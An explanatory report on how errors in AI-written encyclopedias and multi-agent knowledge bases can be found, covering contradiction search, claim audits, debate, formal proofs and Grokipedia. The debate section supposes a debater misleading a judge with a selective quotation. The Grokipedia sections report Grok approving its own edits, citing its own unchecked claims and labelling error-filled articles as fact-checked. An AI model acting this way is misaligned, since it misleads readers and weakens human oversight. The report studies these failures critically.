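The third step separates this from ordinary fact-checking. One claim in a fact-checking data set was that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became the first Duke of Châtellerault in 1492. The summary box in Wikipedia's article on the title gives 1492 as its creation date, so a program that stopped there would mark the claim as supported. In an example from Semnani and colleagues, CLAIRE keeps searching and finds that the text of the same article dates the title to 1515. Another article gives 1492 as the year François was born, which probably explains the mistake.

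Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, were real contradictions. The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The 3.3% figure is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656.

The share of false facts in Wikipedia could be higher or lower than 3.3%, because that figure counts contradicted facts rather than errors. When two facts conflict, the one in the sample may be correct, and a single false date can contradict several true ones. The figure also excludes errors that nothing contradicts.

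Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect tests that take their answers from it. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other passages in Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, the data set that includes the Châtellerault claim. They estimate 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions each meant to have one clear answer. An agent could lose marks on such a test for giving an answer that another Wikipedia article supports.

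Eight experienced Wikipedia editors then tried CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlights suspicious claims. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The group was small, and Semnani and colleagues chose articles they knew contained several contradictions. In an ordinary article, editors would probably spend more of their time on false alarms.

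### How well CLAIRE works without a person

To test CLAIRE on its own, Semnani and colleagues made a data set called WikiCollide. They took 89,300 atomic claims from important Wikipedia articles, used a simple filter to pick out suspicious ones, and had people examine those. The final set has 955 facts, of which 331 conflict with something else in Wikipedia. More than half of the conflicts are about numbers, and in 23% of the conflicts the numbers, often years, differ by one.

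On the test half of the set, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, so it would score a contradicted fact above a consistent one about three times in four. CLAIRE's yes-or-no verdicts were right for 69.3% of the facts, while a program that called every fact consistent would have been right for 59.0%.

A much simpler program, which searched once and made one judgement, had an AUROC of 73.0%, so the repeated searching added only about two points. These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better. The facts were also harder than average, because the filter had already removed most of the obviously consistent ones. But the people who labelled the facts worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, so they would probably have missed any contradiction that its search missed.

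### Contradictions that disappear on inspection

Almost half of the facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample were not confirmed as contradictions. A contradiction guarantees an error only if both statements are about the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. For example, two articles give different birth years for Jonathan Browning, 1859 and 1805, but they refer to a son and his father. Two articles convert the New York subway's 5-cent fare of 1904 into $2 and $1.70 in 2023 money, but the $2 may be rounded. The formulas Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄ both describe the mineral chrysoberyl. CLAIRE also sometimes compared figures from different years, or treated what someone believed as a statement of fact.

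Some subjects produce many apparent contradictions in which both statements are true. In *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026), an AI system compiled a wiki from physics textbooks and reported 19 contradictions. A human review confirmed that the textbooks differed in all 19, but in every case each statement was true in its own area. One pair gave momentum as mass times velocity (p = mv), which holds for everyday objects, and as Planck's constant divided by wavelength (p = h/λ), which holds for a photon. Deleting either formula would have removed a true statement, so the right correction was to add when each one applies.

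A newer system, Kontrast, tries to sort such cases automatically. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, used it to compare answers from Wikipedia tables with Wikidata, a related database of facts. A language model turns a question into a database query, and the program compares the result with the answer from the table. With the largest of three models, the answers that came back fell into these groups:

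- 38.6% were the same.
- 20.7% differed only in detail, for example a film's year of release in one source and its full release dates in the other.
- 2.0% differed because something had changed. A table gave May 2018 for the season finale of the series *Designated Survivor*, but the series later got another season, which ended in June 2019.
- 38.7% were different answers.

Even the last group includes conflicts that are not errors in Wikipedia or Wikidata. Dakar's elevation is given as 22 metres in one and 10 metres in the other, perhaps because the figures refer to different points in the city. In other cases, the language model wrote a query about the wrong thing. The share of answers that differed in any way fell from 68.4% with the smallest model to 61.4% with the largest, which suggests that the checker caused some of the apparent conflicts.

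Reading the surrounding text rules out many apparent contradictions. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding conflicting rules in an organisation's policies. One of its test collections had 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, too many to examine one by one. For each clause, the system has a language model write an imaginary clause that would contradict it, then uses the original and the imaginary clause to search for the 25 most relevant real clauses. A cheap model screens the resulting pairs, and a stronger one judges those that remain.

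The researchers planted 100 contradictions in that collection. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses in each pair, it found 81 of them and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses before and after each one, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Often the neighbouring text contained an exception that resolved the conflict. Giving the checker search tools made it less accurate. The researchers think this was partly because it used unrelated text to explain away real conflicts.

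CLASH still missed about a quarter of the planted contradictions, mostly ones between different documents. It also found five that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual. For example, two university policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

Working out how two statements could both be true is itself a hard task. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on it and found that longer reasoning was associated with less success.

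### Errors that contradict nothing

Other errors never produce a contradiction. If every article that mentions the bridge gives 1931 as its opening year, but it opened in 1933, even a perfect search for contradictions would find nothing. As in a flip, every statement is consistent with the others and wrong. Such errors are especially likely when one model writes many of the articles, or when later articles take their facts from earlier ones.

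Many facts also appear only once. Suppose an encyclopedia contains 1,000 false statements, and 300 of them concern facts that one other article also mentions. If those second mentions are right nine times in ten, a search that found every conflict between articles would expose 270 of the 1,000 errors. If 200 of the second mentions were instead copied from the false statements, and the other 100 were still right nine times in ten, the search would expose only 90, even though the encyclopedia would be no more accurate.

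In practice, a search may not cover every pair of articles either. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki that AI agents compile and maintain, with a log of seven kinds of error, including conflicts between related pages over dates, relationships or other details. The system checks only a sample for these conflicts, so an empty entry in the log doesn't mean there are none.

Editors can also remove a contradiction without removing the error. Suppose one article has the correct date of 1933, another has 1931, and an agent makes them match by changing 1933 to 1931. The encyclopedia now has two wrong dates instead of one, and comparing the articles will no longer reveal the error. The agent should therefore leave both dates in place and mark them as disputed until it has evidence of which one is right.

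## How can evidence settle a disagreement?

An editor who finds two dates for the same bridge can settle the disagreement with evidence that doesn't depend on the agents, such as a newspaper report of the opening. The result still depends on how the editor searches, who reads the evidence and where the sources got their information.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Suppose a draft says that a bridge "opened in 1931, replaced a ferry and was then the longest in the country". An editor, or an agent working for one, can check it in five steps:

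1. Split the text into atomic claims. Here there are three, about the date, the ferry and the length. Each should name the bridge, so that it makes sense alone.
2. Look for evidence without letting the text choose it. A search for "bridge opened 1931" favours pages that contain 1931, so it is safer to search for the name of the bridge.
3. Label each claim supported, refuted or undecided. A source that gives 1933 as the opening year refutes the date. A source that never mentions a ferry leaves that claim undecided.
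4. Find out where each source got its information, and count sources that copied one another as one.
5. Decide, and record the evidence and the reason. An editor who later finds a new document can then reopen the decision without starting again.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits long answers into atomic claims and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. SAFE, from 2024, searches Google for evidence instead.

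*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that doesn't follow the advice in step 2. It searches the web for each claim in the claim's own words. This can still turn up contrary evidence. In one example, an answer placed Mount Rainier in Oregon, and the program corrected it after finding a page that placed the mountain in Washington State. Such a search also finds details that a general article about the subject would leave out. But the program keeps only the most relevant passage from the five pages it finds, so if the pages disagree, it may keep the passage that resembles the claim.

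### An audit of an encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked individual claims from an AI-written encyclopedia to find out how much of it outside sources can confirm. They had GPT-5 mini write an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects linked in that one, and so on, until there were about a million. The model couldn't look anything up.

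For a sample of the articles, a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten atomic claims from each and judged them against either the Wikipedia article on the subject or up to three pages from other websites. Those websites were mostly reference works, government sites, news organisations and academic publishers. The program searched only for the subject's name, so that an article's content could not affect which evidence was used to check it.

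| Subjects | Had usable evidence | Supported | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% |
| Same sample, checked against other websites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 42.8% | 0.7% |
| Subjects missing from Wikipedia, checked against other websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 41.8% | 0.6% |
| One link from the starting article, checked against Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
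| Six links away, checked against Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |

The judge's instructions give the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. Evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that mentions only its location and art courses leaves the claim undecided. Counting undecided claims as false would raise the error rate in the first row from 1.2% to about 32%, while ignoring them would put the share of correct claims at about 97%. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

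As the articles moved further from the starting point, their subjects became more obscure and the share of undecided claims rose from 4% to 43%. In their first paper, Saeed and Razniewski interpret these claims as knowledge that the model has but the evidence can't confirm. Their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), allows that they may be either little-known facts or plausible inventions. That reading is safer because claims that Wikipedia covers tend to be well known, and a model is more likely to get those right, so we can't assume it is as accurate on the rest.

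Saeed and Razniewski also point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's MMLU score. The two figures measure different things, because every MMLU question has an answer in the key and so can't end up undecided.

Searching by name alone can also miss evidence. The opening date of a bridge may appear only in an article about the river or the tram line. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia's article supported four and left six undecided, but other websites supported five of those six. "Undecided" therefore means that the evidence checked so far does not settle the claim, and a wider search can change the label.

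The three models in the study also differed in what they wrote about. Starting from the same article, GPT-5 mini, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model each wrote 120,000 articles, but only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. These shared subjects were mostly well documented already. Wikipedia covered 94% of them and about 72% of the others. Evidence supported 88.6% of GPT-5 mini's claims on the shared subjects, compared with 78.6% in a sample from its whole collection.

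### How far to trust the AI judge

A person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 with each label, and agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 94% of the "undecided" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. On 30 verdicts on evidence from other websites, the reviewer agreed with 93%, 90% and 70%, respectively.

The reviewer saw the judge's verdict and the passages the judge had used. The check therefore shows how well the judge read its evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete or correct. Seeing the verdict may also have made the reviewer more likely to agree with it.

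Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the reviewer's totals for each label were close to the judge's. But the reviewer saw equal numbers of each label, while in the real sample supported claims are more than twice as common as undecided ones. The reviewer rejected 4 of 33 "supported" verdicts and 2 of 33 "undecided" ones. At those rates, the supported share would fall from 68% to 60–62%, because about 8 percentage points would leave the group and at most 2 would join it.

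The share of refuted claims is even less certain. If just one of those 33 supported claims was really false, the corresponding share of the whole sample would be about 2%, more than all the claims the judge marked as refuted. In a separate trial on 500 articles written with the same settings, the judge marked 4.5% of claims as refuted. One of the reported counts must also be wrong, because 82% agreement on the 33 refuted verdicts means the reviewer marked 27 of them as refuted, yet the paper gives the reviewer's total for that label as 24. The audit is therefore good evidence that outside sources leave many claims undecided, but weak evidence that only about 1% are false.

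### Finding where the reasoning splits

Sometimes agents disagree because they reasoned differently, and there is no single fact to look up. The method that Yang and colleagues introduced in February 2026 looks for the point where the agents' reasoning diverges and examines that point instead of counting votes:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree. Agents share a branch as long as they reason alike, and the tree forks where they stop.
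3. At each fork, another language model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It then picks the branch with the better support.
4. The program follows the chosen branches to a final answer.

In one problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before dividing, and another counted seven friends instead of six. Each mistake was easy to spot at the step where the agents' reasoning diverged, and the auditor chose the remaining agent's answer.

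Across four systems of agents and four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the method's accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote. The gains were smaller for stronger models. On school arithmetic, the method added 3.3 to 4.1 points for a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for a Qwen model that was already right more than 92% of the time.

The auditor helps mostly by finding correct answers that were outvoted. When the majority was wrong on an arithmetic problem but at least one agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time. A model that compared the agents' complete solutions did so 7% of the time. When the majority was right, the auditor overruled it in about 3% of cases. The auditor also used about 45% fewer tokens than the model that read complete solutions.

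Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on questions with known answers, partly to stop it from following the majority. On two sets of factual questions, the trained auditor beat a vote by 3.5 and 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 and 2.5 points without the training.

The method can't help when all the agents agree or when none of them is right. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages, three agents gave the same answer 40% of the time, and only 38% of those shared answers matched the key. The true share of correct answers may be higher, because the scoring marks a correct answer wrong if its wording isn't in the key. When the majority was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on a trivia test.

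The auditor is another language model, so its choice is still an opinion. But the tree identifies a smaller question that an external check may be able to answer. For example, a calculator can settle a disagreement about 36/12. If two agents disagree about a bridge because one mistook a report of its reopening for a report of its opening, an editor can read that one report.

### Making each side quote its source

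Debate can work in a similar way if a judge decides the outcome and each side has to quote evidence. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked the quotations that matched it. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

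A matching quotation shows only that the words appear in the source. If a newspaper wrote that "the mayor promised the bridge would open in 1931, but floods delayed it", a debater could accurately quote the first half as evidence that the bridge opened that year. The judge relies on the opponent to supply the rest, and an opponent that makes the same mistake won't do so.

How much debate helps also depends on what information the judge lacks. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information. An editor who can read the newspaper report should therefore read it before arranging a debate about it.

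Later tests used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Those who followed a debate between two AI advisers were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from a single adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

Arguments are less useful when the judge has no way to check them. In 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model read every agent's full reasoning and picked the best answer. It scored 1.3 points lower than a majority vote on trivia and only 0.7 points higher on MuSiQue, a gain that could be due to chance.

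### Proofs that a program accepts

Mathematics has the clearest external check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, people or agents can write definitions, statements and arguments precisely enough for a program to check every step. The program accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones and ultimately from a few basic axioms. Acceptance doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many people or agents believe it.

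In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nikitas (2026) reports in *Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών* that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was working on his own Lean proof, reports on his blog that he compiled the 13.4 million lines of code and confirmed that they pass Lean's checks (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

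Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and Buzzard had been 99.9% sure it was sound. Buzzard writes that the new formal proof adds essentially nothing to the mathematics, though he expects such checking to expose incomplete arguments elsewhere. Bailey (2026) recalls in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that Wiles's first version, from 1993, contained an error that took further work to repair.

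The program had more to find in the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker name trust and consensus among the themes of the classification's history. In 1983, one of the project's leaders announced that the proof was complete, but mathematicians closed a key gap only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

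In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of agents had written in 24 days under the direction of its engineers and mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports many small errors in the published work, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 departures from it that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The experts had been right about the classification, but their agreement had not revealed that one of the published arguments for it was faulty.

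This kind of check also makes the agents' reliability matter less. If 99 attempts at a step fail and one passes, the step has a proof, whereas a majority vote among the same attempts could easily have chosen a wrong one. If every agent shares a misconception about a step, the program will still reject attempts based on it.

### What the program can't judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement has the intended meaning. Suppose someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean forgot to require positive numbers. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no proof would pass. An extra condition is more dangerous, because Lean might accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, a version that covered only exponents both above 2 and below 2 would apply to nothing, and Lean would accept a trivial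 proof.

The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a few lines. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, prints it and notes that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Some intermediate results don't match the papers they come from, because they cover only the special case that the proof needs or use different definitions. Asher's comparison, which relied on two AI agents checking each other, found no mathematical error behind these mismatches. These differences don't affect whether the final theorem holds, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result.

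Checking the statement of the classification takes more work, because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any definition could change its meaning. The axioms also need checking. In an earlier formal version, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wanted to state the theorem without proving it, so he added an axiom that lets Lean accept any statement. He did so openly, and it was sensible for his purpose, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could have mistaken it for a proof.

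A separate project led by Tsinghua University formalised four of the theorems behind the classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that one of the main difficulties was judging whether the code was faithful to the original papers. When the system meets a doubtful case, it stops and passes the case to a person.

Few claims in an encyclopedia allow this kind of check. No proof can show when a bridge opened, because that is a historical fact. A program can check a calculation in the article, such as the bridge's age when it closed, if the dates are right.

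### When sources conflict or copy one another

Counting sources can mislead an editor, just as counting agents can. Suppose a bridge opened in either 1931 or 1933, and both years seem equally likely at first. A newspaper report from the time gives 1933, and the editor judges such a report 20 times as likely if 1933 is right. Five websites give 1931, and each is 4 times as likely to do so if 1931 is right. If the websites are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 4⁵ = 1,024, and the odds favor 1931 by about 51 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, their combined ratio is only 4, and the odds favor 1933 by 5 to 1.

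The editor therefore needs to trace the websites' date to its origin. Citations, publication dates and shared quirks help. If all five websites misspell the engineer's name in the same way, they probably have a common source.

Saeed and Razniewski took one such precaution in their audit of LLMpedia by blocking Wikipedia and sites that copy it when they checked claims against other websites. Those pages would otherwise have counted as new evidence. They also compared articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, and from GPT-5 mini with Wikipedia's articles on 1,000 heavily edited subjects. On a scale of word similarity from 0 to 1, Grokipedia's articles averaged 0.49 and GPT-5 mini's averaged 0.26. Grokipedia's articles were also more than three times as long, which may account for some of the overlap.

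The more similar articles were not more accurate. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims from Grokipedia and refuted 1.8%, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for GPT-5 mini. Grokipedia's articles are longer and may contain more details that Wikipedia leaves out, which would explain some of the gap in supported claims.

Even an article written from memory may not be independent of Wikipedia, since language models usually train on it. If Wikipedia has the wrong date for a bridge, GPT-5 mini may have learned that date, and the audit would mark it as supported. Semnani and colleagues' search, described earlier, found that at least 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else there. That is more than the 1.2% of claims that the audit marked as refuted, so some verdicts could depend on which Wikipedia article the judge read.

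Models often handle conflicting sources badly. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test in which some documents contain false information, some are irrelevant, and some are about different things with the same name. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the right set of answers only about 33% of the time. The researchers then gave each document to a separate agent, so that each had different information to contribute, as in the hidden-profile experiments. The agents discussed their answers, and another model combined the results. This improved accuracy by up to 11 percentage points on one related test and up to 16 on another.

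The right way to handle a conflict between sources depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan and colleagues found that models responded more appropriately when prompted to identify the kind of conflict, though they still made many mistakes.

### When the evidence isn't enough

Good evidence doesn't help if every judge misreads it. A passage saying that a bridge "opened again in 1933" could lead several models to the same wrong date, and their verdicts would look like independent confirmations. The three models that settled bets for Kota all read the same web sources and were often wrong together. Adding more AI judges is therefore a weak safeguard. A better one is to have a person read a sample of the passages before seeing the verdicts, including some that all the judges treated as clear.

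For some questions, no decisive evidence exists. The bridge company's records may have burned, and the two surviving newspapers may give different years. The claim is then undecided, even if nine out of ten agents prefer 1931. The entry can give both years and name the source of each. The editor should also record what they searched and when, so that if a newly digitised archive might settle the question, the next editor will know that nobody has checked it.

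## How could a reference work written by many AI agents be checked?

Editors could compare a random sample of the work's claims with outside sources, including claims that every agent accepts. Hidden votes and searches for contradictions can find many errors with less work, but only a sample can be used to estimate how many remain. Unlike an error in a single answer, an error on one page of a reference work can spread to other pages, which can then be mistaken for evidence that it is correct.

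### Grokipedia

The largest AI-written encyclopedia so far is Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026, xAI claimed more than six million on the site's home page. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grokipedia is therefore produced by many runs of one family of models, rather than by several different models that might catch one another's mistakes.

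Grok also sends suggestions to itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that these had grown to more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. It doesn't accept everything it suggests, but these rates don't show whether the suggestions it accepts are correct. If Grok learned a wrong date in training, it could suggest that date and then accept it on review.

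Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch version with Wikipedia. They found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia had about twice as many citations, but 5.4% of them were to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Those editors have rated only 880 websites, so most citations in both encyclopedias are unrated. Trinity College Dublin reports that a comparison of nearly 18,000 article pairs found many close copies and a substantial group that differed in style, sourcing and political leaning.

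*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) later compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia on 1,000 heavily edited topics, using data from September 2026. Academic and news sources made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia, while user-generated content and publications from campaign groups and think tanks made up a larger share. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites. The results may differ because one study classified individual citations and the other classified websites, or because Grokipedia changed between the two studies. Neither result shows how often the articles are correct.

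The claim-by-claim audit by Saeed and Razniewski, described earlier, comes closer to that. When they checked Grokipedia against websites other than Wikipedia, the evidence supported 73.4% of its claims, refuted 1.7% and left 24.9% undecided. The articles covered some of the best-documented subjects, so the share of undecided claims is probably higher in articles on other subjects.

Someone who knows a subject well can find errors that such an audit would miss. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) that he found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. The article was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors. One of Grokipedia's errors was an award from Manhattan College that he never won. An AI judge comparing this claim with Wikipedia's article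 would probably mark it undecided, because few articles list awards that a person did not win.

A second Grokipedia article combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Searching for evidence by name can make this error harder to catch, since the search may return pages about either man. LLMpedia has a related weakness, because it treats different places as one subject if articles link to them simply as "Dresden". Adair's article is a single case, so it can't establish an error rate for six million others. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacks.

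Some citations don't support the text. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) gives the example of Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist, which said that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a list of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017.

Outsiders can also learn from a record of changes, if the record is accurate. DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages for *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* and found no decisions on suggested edits since late April, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Many edits once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had changed the passages they referred to. In the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of these edits seemed to be in the text anyway. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

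Most published figures on Grokipedia describe an early version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that all previous studies used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2.

### When an error becomes its own source

Suppose an agent writes, without a source, that a bridge opened in 1931, and a travel website copies the date. A second agent then sees that the sentence has no citation and cites the website. The sentence now looks better supported, although there is no new evidence for the date. This is called circular citation, or sometimes citogenesis, after a strip in the web comic *xkcd*.

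Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations that people had held with Grok itself and then shared. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok ended its reply by describing some of the material as speculative. A claim from that reply appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation as its source. These conversations are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, and the study didn't measure how many contained errors, but they show that Grok can cite its own claims in Grokipedia without any person checking them.

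The loop can also run through other companies' products. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 estimate that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. If a chatbot takes the date of the bridge from Grokipedia and someone posts the chatbot's answer on a website, an agent that reads the website may not be able to tell that the date came from Grokipedia.

If the encyclopedia stores the date each claim first appeared, a program can flag any source published later, since that source may have taken the claim from the encyclopedia. Such a source may still be good, but only if it leads back to a record independent of the encyclopedia, such as a document from the 1930s. Shared mistakes can also be a clue that one text was copied from another. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on an Indian power station both contained the words "Commissioned on 1996".

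An agent's memory needs the same suspicion, because the model may have trained on the travel website.

### What Wikipedia does when editors disagree

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle disputes with published sources, not personal knowledge. Its rules require that readers be able to trace information to a reliable source, and forbid original research. Articles may not cite other Wikipedia articles as sources, which rules out the most direct kind of circular citation.

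If one editor changes 1931 to 1933 and another changes it back, they are expected to discuss it on the article's public talk page, where they compare sources and can ask other editors to join in. The quality of the arguments should decide the matter, rather than a count of votes. If good sources conflict and none is clearly better, the article can give both dates and say where each comes from. Anyone can reopen the question later with new evidence, and the old versions and arguments remain available. Rules on behaviour include a limit on how often an editor may undo other people's changes to a page. An elected Arbitration Committee deals with serious misconduct but doesn't decide which version of an article is true.

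Agents could follow the rules about sources and records at least as consistently as people do. A program could reject any date without a citation and keep every earlier version and the reason for each change.

The social rules are harder to apply to AI agents. Most edits on Wikipedia stand because nobody objects, which is some evidence that they are right when the readers know different things. If a thousand agents share a misconception about the bridge, none of them will object to it. Wikipedia also forbids using several accounts to make a view look more popular, but several agents running on one model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Many agents also keep no memory between tasks, so a warning may not change what they do.

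### Encyclopedias edited by several AIs

People on internet forums have proposed encyclopedias edited by several AI models. In one proposal from 2025, models could vote on one another's changes or veto them. The article would give the agreed text, and models that disagreed could set out their view alongside it, in something like a talk page. The aim was to reveal whether a company had instructed its model to take a particular side. People could comment, but not edit. In another proposal, a non-profit would choose the models and give the most authority to those that had proved most reliable. Someone else suggested translating the French, German and Russian Wikipedia articles on a subject and having a model look for differences.

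Visible dissent, like a record of first answers, would help readers see where to look further, especially if the dissenting model cites a source. It would not help when every model makes the same mistake.

A much more detailed plan comes from Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, which describes a protocol for deciding what a shared collection of knowledge should contain:

1. An agent proposes a new passage or a change. A program checks the format, looks for duplicates and notifies agents that follow the subject.
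2. If no established agent objects within a set time, such as three hours, the program accepts the passage.
3. An objection, or a sensitive subject, leads to a formal review. The reviewers may discuss the passage for a limited time, but can't vote yet.
4. Each reviewer votes for or against the passage, or abstains, and gives a reason such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". The votes stay hidden until voting closes. The program then adds them up, giving more weight to reviewers with better reputations.
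5. If the result is unclear, a trusted agent or a panel decides. People handle cases that remain contested.
6. A trusted agent can dispute an accepted passage later. Reviewers who took no part in the first decision judge the dispute, and the bar for removing a passage is higher than the bar for accepting one.
7. If the dispute succeeds, the program retracts the passage. It can return only after a waiting period, with new evidence or a substantial revision.

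The second step is the weakest for a date like 1931, because an agent that knows nothing about the bridge has no reason to object. Hiding the votes stops reviewers from copying them, but reviewers can still influence one another in the discussion beforehand. The protocol allows reviewers to write down their assessments before the discussion, but doesn't require it.

### What the simulation tested

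Johnson tested parts of the protocol with 100 simulated agents. These were not language models. They followed seven fixed types of behaviour, such as voting honestly, approving everything, copying the voter with the best reputation or building up trust and then abusing it. In each run, they judged 1,000 passages whose quality the program had set in advance. The table shows precision, the share of accepted passages that were good:

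| | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents (stress test) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Protocol with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |

The full protocol beat a majority vote by 3.5 percentage points in the first setting and 6.7 in the second. It also accepted more of the good passages. But 17% to 19% of the passages it accepted did not meet the standard.

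Hiding the votes made the largest difference of any single feature, but the size of the effect depends on how many simulated agents copy others, and Johnson chose that number. The experiments on conformity described earlier are better evidence that real agents are inclined to copy. The simulation also left out the harder problem of shared error. Its honest agents judged each passage by its true quality, and it had no group of honest agents that all believed the same wrong date.

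The simulation did not test the discussion stage either. It made agents that took part in discussion more accurate by assumption, yet precision was almost the same without discussion. It also left out arbitration and acceptance by silence, and the penalties for misconduct never came into effect.

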